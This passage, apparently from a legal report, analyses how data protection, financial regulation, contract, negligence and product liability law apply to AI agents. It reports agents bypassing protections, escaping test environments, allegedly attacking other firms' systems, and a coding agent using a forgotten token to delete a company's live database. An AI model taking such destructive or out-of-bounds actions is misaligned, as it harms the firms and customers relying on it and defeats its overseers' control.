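The supply chain also limits what the bank knows. For example, the model's developer may know that the model misjudges customers who write in poor English, but keep this confidential for commercial reasons. Reed and colleagues argue that banks are still answerable for such "risks they cannot understand or control".

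Regulators also learn less from a failure when an agent caused it. They normally study a failure at one firm so they can warn others, but an agent's mistake in one case gives little indication of whether that agent, or a similar one elsewhere, will repeat it.

This argument holds better for what an organisation can know about an agent's actions than for what it can control. According to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, holds that organisations can still control which actions an agent may take and which information it can reach. The bank may not know which accounts the agent will open, but it can block the agent's access to the call notes.

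Reed and colleagues similarly argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions is not enough, and that technical limits must confine what it can do. They cite two enforcement cases that only weakly support this. The German fine against the clothing chain H&M concerned notes managers kept on employees' private lives, and the ICO closed its case on Snap's chatbot after Snap improved its risk assessment. The GDPR supports their argument better because it requires companies to build data protection into a system's design.

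### Searching customer records

The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. The bank holds transaction records to make payments and manage accounts. Checking whether borrowers can repay is probably compatible with those purposes. Inferring from pharmacy payments that a customer is ill, or using the list of struggling customers to sell them another loan, would be much harder to justify.

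The agent's goal does not distinguish between these uses. Illness may well explain why someone has fallen behind on payments, so an agent looking for people in difficulty has a reason to look for signs of illness. A curious employee could do the same, but an agent could search every account in an afternoon.

Data minimisation requires the bank to use only the data its purpose requires. Retrieving a record already counts as processing it, so the rule covers the search as well as what follows. In the Hong Kong experiment, only the emails counted as breaches, but under the GDPR a bank would have to justify the search too. A check just before the agent acts would therefore come too late to cover the search.

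The bank could instead have ordinary software pick out accounts with two missed payments and give the agent only those, without the transaction details. This would miss customers whose wages have stopped but who have not yet missed a payment. To find them, the bank could add stopped wages as a criterion. A person would then have decided that this data is necessary and could explain why.

### Who answers for the data

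Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions.

| Party | Likely role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Controller | Nothing the agent does, since the bank chose to use it |
| The provider that hosts the agent | Processor | Using customers' records to improve its own product makes it a controller for that use |
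| The model developer | Processor working for the provider | The same |
| A tool the agent finds and sends records to | Unclear, and probably without a contract | The bank approves it and a contract covers it |
| The agent | None | It is not a legal person |

The tool in the fourth row is the difficult case because a processor needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor, and a contract must pass on the data protection duties to the new processor. An agent that discovers a useful service while working and sends it customer records can break these rules before anyone at the bank knows about the service. The practical solution is to restrict the agent to an approved list of tools.

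Reed and colleagues see no basis for the bank to argue that the agent, not the bank, decided to read the call notes, because choosing to use an agent is itself a decision about how to process the data. They describe a similar case in which the Dutch tax authority's scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this. The scoring system was not an agent, but greater autonomy seems unlikely to strengthen the argument.

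In practice the duty is less strict, because regulators' enforcement policies are often lenient towards firms that followed official guidance and may ask them only to prevent the same failure in future. Reed and colleagues call the resulting standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than an absolute duty. Firms that use agents cannot easily rely on this leniency, because the ICO's guidance on AI still covered only systems from before generative AI when Reed and colleagues wrote in July 2026.

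They also worry that regulation rewards firms for not monitoring their agents. A bank that monitors its agent closely produces evidence of its own breaches, and a bias found under financial rules may also expose it to liability under data protection and equality law. The GDPR partly deals with this by requiring controllers to show that they comply, which a bank with no logs cannot do. The incentive not to monitor is stronger under rules that make a firm liable only for what it knew.

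### When a person has to make the decision

The GDPR places extra restrictions on decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing credit is a standard example. A lower credit limit may leave a customer unable to pay for a car repair, whereas a message about free debt advice has little effect. The UK has relaxed the restrictions on solely automated decisions.

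| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with exceptions | Allowed, with safeguards |
| When a company may do it | The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents | On almost any lawful basis, though narrower conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records |
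| What the person can ask for | A human to intervene, a chance to put their side, and a way to contest the decision | Much the same |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 somewhat, so that a company could rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it.

The limits do not apply if a person really makes the decision. The UK test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The EU's data protection authorities say in their joint guidelines that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

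Courts have looked at what human reviewers do in practice. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers had been little more than symbolic. Neither judgment binds a British court, but both show how a bank's approval step could fail. The table applies the courts' reasoning to the bank.

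| What the bank's employee does | Is the decision still solely automated? |
|---|---|
| Reads the account and the customer's messages, and sometimes leaves the limit alone | No |
| Approves 200 cuts at once after reading the agent's summaries | Almost certainly |
| Looks at a case only if the customer complains | Yes, because the review comes after the decision |
| Writes the rule that the agent applies to each account | Yes, because nobody considers the individual customer |
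| Reads every case but follows the agent 99% of the time | It depends on whether the employee considers each case independently |

The last row is the hardest to settle because close agreement can result from either an accurate agent or an inattentive reviewer, as with the override rate for invoices.

Even a conscientious supervisor may lack the information needed to catch an agent's mistake. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists four things a supervisor needs: the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures for what to do next. An agent can make the facts hard to get, because the supervisor may see only its final output, while the mistake happened in an earlier search or at an outside service whose logs belong to someone else. For example, the supervisor will not be able to tell from a recommendation that the agent confused two customers with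 the same name.

Approval also covers only the cases that reach the reviewer. If the agent picks 300 customers out of 200,000 for help, a person may check all 300 carefully while nobody considers the customers it wrongly left out. Leaving a customer out is probably not a "significant" decision if they miss a leaflet, but it might be if they miss a payment holiday. The bank's staff could check a sample of the rejected cases, which would catch some of these errors, but a person would still not have decided the rest.

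### The ICO's enquiries

The ICO has begun to ask developers about agents directly. Its announcement of 8 October 2026, *ICO secures changes from leading AI developers as scrutiny extends to AI agents*, mostly concerned how companies handle personal data in their models. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that ten developers had made or promised changes, including clearer information and stronger ways for people to exercise their rights.

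The ICO also said it had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections, and some had reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. These are enquiries, and the ICO did not announce that any of the four had broken the law. However, it has opened a formal investigation into Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Stan reported that this investigation was still under way.

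On the same day, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, closing on 20 November. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) groups the questions under six themes: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose, and lawfulness. The bank could answer some of them from its contracts. It could answer others, such as which suppliers handled a particular customer's data during one task, only if it had logged the agent's tool calls. Heaton, a technology consultant, adds that small firms are heard least in such exercises.

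The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which would carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts must take it into account where relevant. According to its *Next steps*, the ICO also planned to consult during 2026 on updating its guidance to reflect the 2025 Act. In the meantime, the ICO's *Innovation opportunities* calls data protection compliance "a minimum threshold" for everyone who develops or deploys an agent.

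### A named person at the bank

Data protection law holds the bank responsible as an organisation, while UK financial regulation also holds individuals responsible through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. A regulator must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Each year, the bank must also certify that staff below that level are fit for their roles if those roles could seriously harm customers.

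The regime assumes that people delegate to other people. One of its conduct rules requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to delegate only to an "appropriate person" and to oversee the work effectively. An agent is not a person, and nobody certifies it each year. The most natural reading is that the manager delegates to whoever runs the agent and remains responsible for overseeing both. The regime already requires certification for staff who approve and monitor trading algorithms. Regulators could extend that requirement to people who approve agents for work with customers.

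Responsibility can still be unclear inside the bank. One executive may be responsible for how the bank treats borrowers and another for its technology, and a harmful cut in credit limits could fall under both.

Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, considered this problem in a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat customers. The Mills Review drew on 140 written submissions. It describes five roles that a person can have as AI takes on more of the work:

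- **Operator:** the person uses AI as a tool.
- **Collaborator:** the person and the AI plan and act together.
- **Consultant:** the AI recommends, and the person decides.
- **Approver:** the AI prepares actions, and the person authorises them.
- **Observer:** the AI acts within agreed limits, and the person monitors the results.

In the third role, the AI is the consultant. The bank's staff would be approvers if they signed off on each credit limit cut, and observers if they only watched the monthly totals.

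Mills found that accountability becomes harder to trace towards the observer end, especially when models change and firms depend on outside suppliers. In a passage that Reed and colleagues quote, the review warns of a gap between what AI-mediated decisions do and the regulator's ability "to identify a de facto responsible party". The regime always names a responsible manager, but that manager may have been unable to influence the outcome. In that case, a penalty would be unfair, and the regulator might also be unable to prove that the manager had failed to take reasonable steps.

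Firms wanted to know how to comply with the accountability regime as they automate, but none asked the Mills Review to change it. The review agreed that the regime still applies. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify this and to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. The FCA has since published findings on firms' use of AI, but the lawyer David Rundle argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

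In the United States, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokerage firms, has been more specific about the hazards. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and take so many steps that the result is hard to audit. It suggests that firms consider tracking agents' actions, restricting what they can do and deciding where a person must be involved. These suggestions create no new duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rules still apply. A compliance officer would find FINRA's list more useful for choosing controls, though the British regime makes it clearer who at the firm will have to explain a failure.

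### Bringing suppliers into the rules

If the firm lacks knowledge that its suppliers have, regulators can try to make the suppliers share it. Reed and colleagues propose keeping the regulated firm primarily responsible but bringing its suppliers within the rules, starting with contracts. The FCA already requires firms that outsource important work to secure terms that oblige the supplier to disclose developments that could affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms to financial firms.

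AI suppliers will probably resist similar promises about agents, because unexpected behaviour is the main risk and neither side can price it. A regulator could help by publishing a list of what firms should find out from their suppliers. The list would not bind suppliers, but a small bank could point to it when a large supplier refused to answer.

The UK can also regulate some suppliers directly. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated company must assess itself and submit to a review every year, and test how it would cope with disruption. Reed and colleagues expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026. Designation would help if a model that many banks rely on stopped working, but it would do much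 less for a customer whose limit an agent cut by mistake while every system was running normally.

They also want supervisors to monitor agents in real time instead of relying on reports afterwards. Software would have to do most of this monitoring because there would be so much activity, and Mills recommends that the FCA build such a system. It could spot patterns that no single bank can see, such as agents at several banks cutting limits for the same kind of customer. But if it ran on the same models as the banks' agents, it might miss the same problems they do.

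Reed and colleagues suggest that large AI providers, rather than the regulator, might analyse risks to the whole system, because only the providers have the expertise. The possible influence of Microsoft's money deserves most attention here, since the suggestion would give a company like Microsoft a say in judging the risks of its own products. Most of their proposals, however, would add to its obligations.

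Their standard for judging an agent's decisions is simple: it should do at least as well as a human in the same situation. This is workable because people already know how to judge a loan officer. But it compares one decision with one decision, while an agent's mistakes may all have the same cause. Suppose that staff make $n = 10{,}000$ decisions on credit limits and get each one wrong independently with probability $p = 0.01$. They will make about 100 mistakes, with a standard deviation of

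$$\sqrt{np(1-p)} \approx 10$$

so a total above 130 would be rare. Now suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of misreading a new data field, and that this would make all 10,000 decisions wrong. The expected number of mistakes is still 100, and the agent is as accurate as the staff on average, but one time in a hundred it harms every customer in the batch. A standard for agents would therefore have to limit how many customers a single mistake can affect. The bank could do this by releasing cuts in small batches and checking the results of each before the next.

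## Who is liable when an agent causes harm or makes a contract

Regulators can penalise a company whose agent breaks the rules, but someone who has lost money usually has to recover it under the law of contract, negligence or product liability. Regulators in the United States and Britain have said that a company cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that its agent acted autonomously. This does not settle which company should pay when several are involved.

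### The regulators' position

On 25 September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compared an agent to a tool. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson also accused companies of describing agents as if they were people to avoid liability. Ferguson does not want new laws until existing consumer protection and product liability law has proved insufficient.

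The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could act against a provider that advertised safeguards its agent lacked. It has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over agents that got out of their test environments. But only the FTC can enforce that ban, so a business that has lost data cannot sue under it.

Ferguson has also been reluctant to blame toolmakers for what others do with their products. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the FTC later cancelled the order. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Ferguson asked whether an innocent user of an agent should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw. Most companies using agents would want an answer to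 that question, but Ferguson left it open.

Hacking law has a related gap. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, there may be no person who intended the break-in.

In Britain, the four regulators in the DRCF published a joint statement on 30 October. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) says the statement explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together on them. In November, DRCF published a letter to ministers on what the regulators expect of firms that sell such agents. The typical case is a shopping agent that acts for a consumer rather than a manufacturer's invoice agent, although much of the same law may apply to the invoice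 agent too.

The Competition and Markets Authority, one of the four, had already issued guidance in March for businesses that deploy agents. According to the accompanying research, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, greater autonomy "also brings greater responsibility". An agent's mistake can concern several regulators. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming service, which could involve all four. Regulators can sometimes order a firm to compensate its customers, but courts decide under private law how a deployer, a provider and a model developer share a loss.

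### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that someone authorises to act for them. Better Markets' *When the machine decides liability* gives estate agents and financial brokers as examples. Such an agent has a duty to act in the client's best interest, and its acts can bind the client. An AI agent cannot fill this role because it is not a legal person. It cannot owe anyone a duty, and nobody can sue it or collect damages from it.

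Courts sometimes treat a company that supplies AI as a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US judge in July 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The alleged agent was Workday, not its software. If the claim succeeds, rejected applicants will be able to hold the provider liable as well as the employer.

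Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised that employee with care. This rule does not apply to software, which is not a legal agent and cannot commit the legal wrong that the rule requires. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements of English law, takes the same view in a January 2026 draft statement on AI harms.

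If a bookkeeping firm's employee carelessly wipes a client's files, the client can claim compensation from the firm without showing that the firm itself was careless. If the firm's AI agent wipes them, the client has to show that the firm broke its contract or failed to take care, or that the agent was a defective product. A company that delegates to software may therefore carry less legal risk than one that delegates to staff.

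### How an agent can commit a company to a contract

The lack of legal personality matters less for contracts, because the law can treat the agent as a company's means of acting. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual", and it allows two such programs to form a contract even if no person knew about the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

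The E-SIGN Act does not explain when an action is attributable to a person. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, does so in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. Under the model law, the parties can agree on their own procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The model law is a template and has no legal force until a legislature adopts it.

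#### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic, which sells agents, regards legal responsibility for an agent's actions as unsettled. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) is based on a draft prospectus for the company's stock market listing. According to Free Press Journal, which relays Reuters' reporting, the draft says it is uncertain whether and when an agent's action can legally bind the person or organisation that deployed it. Anthropic published the filing on 26 October as *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

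Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later complain that nobody warned them. The passage therefore doesn't show that Anthropic expects courts to release users from their agents' contracts. The doubt is still reasonable, because the American statutes deal with the objection that no human took part but leave open whether the agent stayed within its authority.

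According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, liability for what a consumer's agent does probably depends on how much authority the consumer delegated, whether the set-up gave the seller reason to rely on the agent, and which confirmations were built into the process. It is also unclear whether a consumer has agreed to terms of use that only the agent saw. Cyberattacks make authority even harder to judge. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that agency law presumes a clean delegation from one party to another, but an attacker can redirect an AI agent against its own user.

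#### What Moffatt decided

The best-known case of a company denying responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. This contradicted another page of the airline's website, and Air Canada refused the refund. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

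In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. People often cite the case as proof that a company is bound by whatever its agent agrees to, but the tribunal's finding was narrower. The chatbot gave information and did not buy or sell anything, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

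*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a similar German ruling from June 2026. Google argued that users know not to blindly trust its AI search summaries, but the court held it liable, calling the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". That case also concerned statements, not transactions, but a court that attributes a chatbot's words to the company seems unlikely to treat an agent's purchase as nobody's act.

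#### An order for 5,000 boxes

Suppose a café chain tells its agent to reorder 50 boxes of paper cups at $40 each. The agent orders 5,000, so the bill is $200,000 instead of $2,000. The chain authorised the agent to buy cups from this supplier, so its best argument is probably mistake.

In US law, a party can often get out of a contract made by mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. English law is stricter and generally requires the other side to have actually known. The UNCITRAL model law includes an optional rule written for automated systems. Under it, a seller cannot rely on an order placed by a café chain's agent if the chain could not reasonably have expected the order and the seller knew, or should have known, that the chain did not expect it.

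| What the seller knew | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The chain has bought 50 boxes a month for two years, and a sales clerk noticed the jump but shipped the order | The chain can probably cancel, even under the stricter English rule |
| The chain is a new customer of a wholesaler that often sells 5,000 boxes | The chain has to honour the order |
| The seller's website accepted the order and no person saw it | Unclear; a court might look at how the seller designed the website |
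| The seller's own agent flagged the order as unusual and accepted it | Unclear; a court would have to decide whether a log entry counts as the seller's knowledge |

The closest precedent for the website is *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. The court asked what the programmer of the winning software had known or believed. It let the trades stand because he had not known that the other side would be trading by mistake. That test suits a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but it is less useful for an agent, whose designer may have had no beliefs about an order like this one.

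The café chain will also find it harder to argue that this error was unexpected as agents become known for making such errors. A confirmation step would help more than a legal argument. The chain could tell its suppliers in advance that any order above 200 boxes needs a named employee's approval, and a supplier that ignored this would struggle to claim that it had relied on the agent.

Even if the chain loses, it may not owe $200,000. If it refuses the extra 4,950 boxes, the seller can usually claim the difference between the contract price and the market price. If the boxes would now sell for $34, that is

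$$4{,}950 \times (\$40 - \$34) = \$29{,}700$$

plus the seller's costs. If the cups carried the chain's logo, nobody else would want them, and the claim could approach the full price. An agent that orders standard goods can therefore do less damage than one that orders the same value of custom goods.

### Negligence

Someone without a contract to rely on will usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

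Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a company that uses an agent should not be able to defend itself by saying the harm was unforeseeable because nobody can predict the agent's exact steps. Courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and the precise way it came about does not matter. The press has widely reported agents that exceeded their instructions and did irreversible damage. On this view, a deployer therefore knows or ought to know that an agent can act unpredictably and cause such harm.

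This seems right for common failures such as deleted data and mistaken payments. It is less certain for a kind of harm that no agent has caused before. A small company might also argue that it could not have known what specialists knew.

Foreseeable harm is not enough on its own, because the defendant must also have been careless. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

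$$B < P \times L$$

If searching a company's files for stray access tokens costs $500 in staff time and removes a 1% chance of losing $200,000, the company should do the search, because it prevents an expected loss of $2,000. For agents, nobody has a good estimate of the probability of harm, so courts will probably rely more on what similar companies do and on published guidance. Wallsten and Lam expect courts to use NIST's standards in this way.

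Negligence law also limits which losses people can recover. Courts in the United States and England readily award damages for injury and damaged property, but they often reject claims for purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship. Many losses caused by business agents are purely financial.

### Product liability

Product liability concerns the condition of the product. In its strict form, it makes a manufacturer liable for a defect even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care.

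| | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant has to prove | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable kind of harm | A defect that caused the harm |
| Most likely defendant | Whoever failed to take care, often the deployer | The manufacturer, usually the agent's provider, and sometimes a component's maker |
| Is taking care a defence? | Yes | Generally no |

Whether a claim is based on negligence or strict liability could decide the outcome when an agent causes harm. A provider might test thoroughly and still sell an agent that occasionally deletes the wrong data. A negligence claim might fail because the provider did all it reasonably could, but a strict liability claim could still succeed if the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

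#### The EU's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will cover products that reach the market or go into service after that date. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

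A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. As Blycha and colleagues note, courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A provider may therefore be liable even if the agent worked properly when sold. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only need to show that one is likely. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, which plausibly includes the developer of the model inside an agent.

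The Directive nevertheless covers few of the losses described so far. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, purely financial loss, or discrimination on its own. Someone whose agent deleted their family photos might have a claim, but a company that lost its booking database or a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected would not.

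For other claims, people in the EU depend on each country's own law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

#### Britain and the United States

Britain has kept a version of the EU's older rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as goods or electricity. An agent that customers use over the internet does not fit easily into either category. The Taskforce's draft statement, which treats existing English law as able to deal with AI, therefore matters mainly for negligence and contract.

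In the United States, the law varies by state, and claims about a product's design or warnings often depend on whether the maker acted reasonably, much as negligence claims do. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its public filing of product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure-to-warn claims. Anthropic also says in the filing that it is unsettled whether AI systems are products or services. The classification matters because strict liability generally applies to products, while someone suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness.

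### California's rule on autonomy

Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute makes the regulators' position a rule in private lawsuits, and its wording is broad enough to cover model developers, providers and deployers.

AB 316 does not make any defendant automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that someone else was more to blame. A provider cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that it could not have foreseen the harm and that the deployer should never have left the token there. Few courts would have accepted the agent's autonomy as a defense anyway, so the statute probably changes less than its supporters hope.

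Srinivasan (2026) sees a larger gap where agents from different developers combine without a person authorising the combination. AB 316 prevents all the developers from blaming autonomy but does not divide the loss between them. Srinivasan suggests three ways a legislature could do so:

- **Joint and several liability:** the victim can collect the whole amount from any one of the developers, who then settle the shares among themselves.
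- **Proportional fault:** each developer pays according to its share of the blame.
- **A presumption:** the developer of the agent that directed the others bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise.

Joint and several liability is best for a victim who cannot tell which agent failed, but it could make a small developer pay for a large one's mistake. Proportional fault is fairer to developers but requires the victim to find out what each agent did. Srinivasan would also require a log at every handoff and an identity standard that links each agent to its developer, since no rule for dividing a loss works without that information.

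### Who could have paid for the PocketOS loss

At PocketOS, a coding agent found a forgotten access token and deleted the company's live database. Brinsa (2026) uses the case in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* to argue that responsibility should fall on whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. These roles were split among different companies. The provider and PocketOS both wrote instructions, PocketOS created the token, and Railway decided what the token could do.

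No court has ruled on the case, and the result would depend on the contracts and on which state's law applied. Since Railway recovered the data, the remaining loss would mostly be staff time, refunds and lost customers. The table lists the most plausible claims under general principles of American law.

| PocketOS's claim against | Best argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The provider of Cursor | It advertised protection against destructive commands, and its software did not stop one | Its contract terms, and the token that PocketOS left in a file |
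| Anthropic, the model developer | It knew that its model sometimes breaks written rules | PocketOS's loss was financial, and the provider decided how to use the model |
| Railway, the cloud host | Its API deleted the volume and backups at once, with no confirmation | Its contract terms, and the fact that the request came with a valid token |

The claim against the provider is probably the strongest if the advertising was specific. PocketOS could argue that it relied on a false description, which avoids the difficult question of whether the agent was defective. The exact wording would matter, because a promise to block dangerous commands typed into a terminal might not cover a request to another company's API.

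The claim against Railway does not depend on AI. PocketOS would argue that a reasonable host warns customers when a token for managing web domains can also delete data. US courts do not normally accept a later repair, such as the undo window Railway added to its API, as proof of earlier fault. But Railway's dashboard already had that window, so PocketOS could point to the dashboard to show that a safer design was available. AB 316 might not apply to Railway because it did not develop, modify or use the agent. Railway could therefore blame the agent more easily than the other companies could.

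PocketOS would be a defendant as well. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS and could claim from it if those contracts promised a reliable service, without needing to know anything about the agent. PocketOS would then have to try to recover the money from its suppliers.

#### How contract terms shift the loss

Software contracts usually limit what a customer can recover. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of All Consequential and Indirect Damages* records that Anthropic's API terms exclude liability for indirect and consequential damages, which often include lost business. ConductAtlas found such exclusions on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Terms published by Anthropic also make users responsible for all activity under their accounts, and a provider could argue that this includes whatever an agent does while logged in.

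Many contracts also cap the total, often at the fees paid over the past year. If a supplier's share of the blame is $s_i$, the loss is $L$ and the supplier's cap is $C_i$, the customer recovers

$$\sum_i \min(s_i L,\; C_i)$$

As an invented example, suppose the accident cost PocketOS $100,000 and a court put 45% of the blame on PocketOS, 30% on the provider and 25% on Railway. Without liability caps, PocketOS would recover $55,000. If the caps were $2,400 for the provider and $6,000 for Railway, it would recover $8,400 and bear almost 92% of the loss. A small customer's annual fees are often tiny compared with the damage an agent can do, so caps based on those fees could affect how much the customer recovers far more than the division of blame does.

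Many US courts will not let a company rely on a liability cap if it was grossly negligent or committed fraud, and English courts can refuse to enforce unreasonable standard terms. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic warned investors its own caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about autonomous agents. A cap binds only the parties to the contract, so a rental customer injured by an agent's mistake could sue the provider regardless of the terms PocketOS had accepted.

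A large company can negotiate a higher liability cap or ask the provider to cover third-party claims, but a small one normally has to accept the standard terms. A company like PocketOS therefore loses less money by limiting the agent's access than by hoping for compensation.

### Whether model developers escape liability

Rossini sees the most serious gaps in the liability of model developers, and the PocketOS example shows how one can arise. The developer usually has no contract with the deployer, another company chose the tools and instructions, and courts are reluctant to award damages for financial loss outside a contract. The developer may therefore have the least legal reason to reduce the risk, even though it knows most about the model's failings and is best placed to do so.

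According to The Regulatory Review, Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven takes the opposing view that existing law can adapt to AI agents without fundamental change. General principles such as reasonable care and mistake apply to agents, as the café chain and bookkeeping firm examples show, though the results are sometimes uncertain. Better Markets describes a lawsuit over a company's use of an algorithm on vulnerable patients. The court treated the AI as the company's tool and ordered the company to open the algorithm to inspection. Such orders can give victims some of the evidence they lack.

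Model developers also face legal action. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. The case follows incidents in which OpenAI's agents allegedly attacked other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. The lawsuit could clarify how much care a developer must take, although OpenAI was running those agents itself. A developer whose model fails inside another company's product can much more easily blame someone else.

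The two views conflict less if one considers each type of victim separately. A consumer in the EU injured by a defective agent will probably have a good claim, possibly against the model developer too. A business with a financial loss will usually have to rely on its contracts. Courts deliberately restrict other claims for such losses because businesses can divide risks between themselves in advance, but that reasoning is weak when a small deployer can neither negotiate the terms nor find out how often the model fails. A person with no contract and only a financial loss is worst off. If an agent wrongly told a car-rental customer that a booking did not exist, and the customer missed a job interview as a result, the model developer is unlikely to be liable under any of these rules.

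These gaps matter more where governments rely on lawsuits to keep AI safe, because the threat of a lawsuit makes a company more careful only if the suit could succeed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents, and that Congress is drafting bills.

Strict liability for whoever deploys an agent would close some of the gaps. Blycha and colleagues call this an open question, but warn that companies might stop using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. A more limited reform would make companies liable for their agents as they are for their employees, but only where the agent did something that would have been wrongful if a person had done it. The bookkeeping firm's client could then recover the cost of the wiped files without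 proving that the firm was careless. The firm would still have to recover its own loss from the provider or the model developer, so the reform would do little for small deployers unless it also restricted liability caps.
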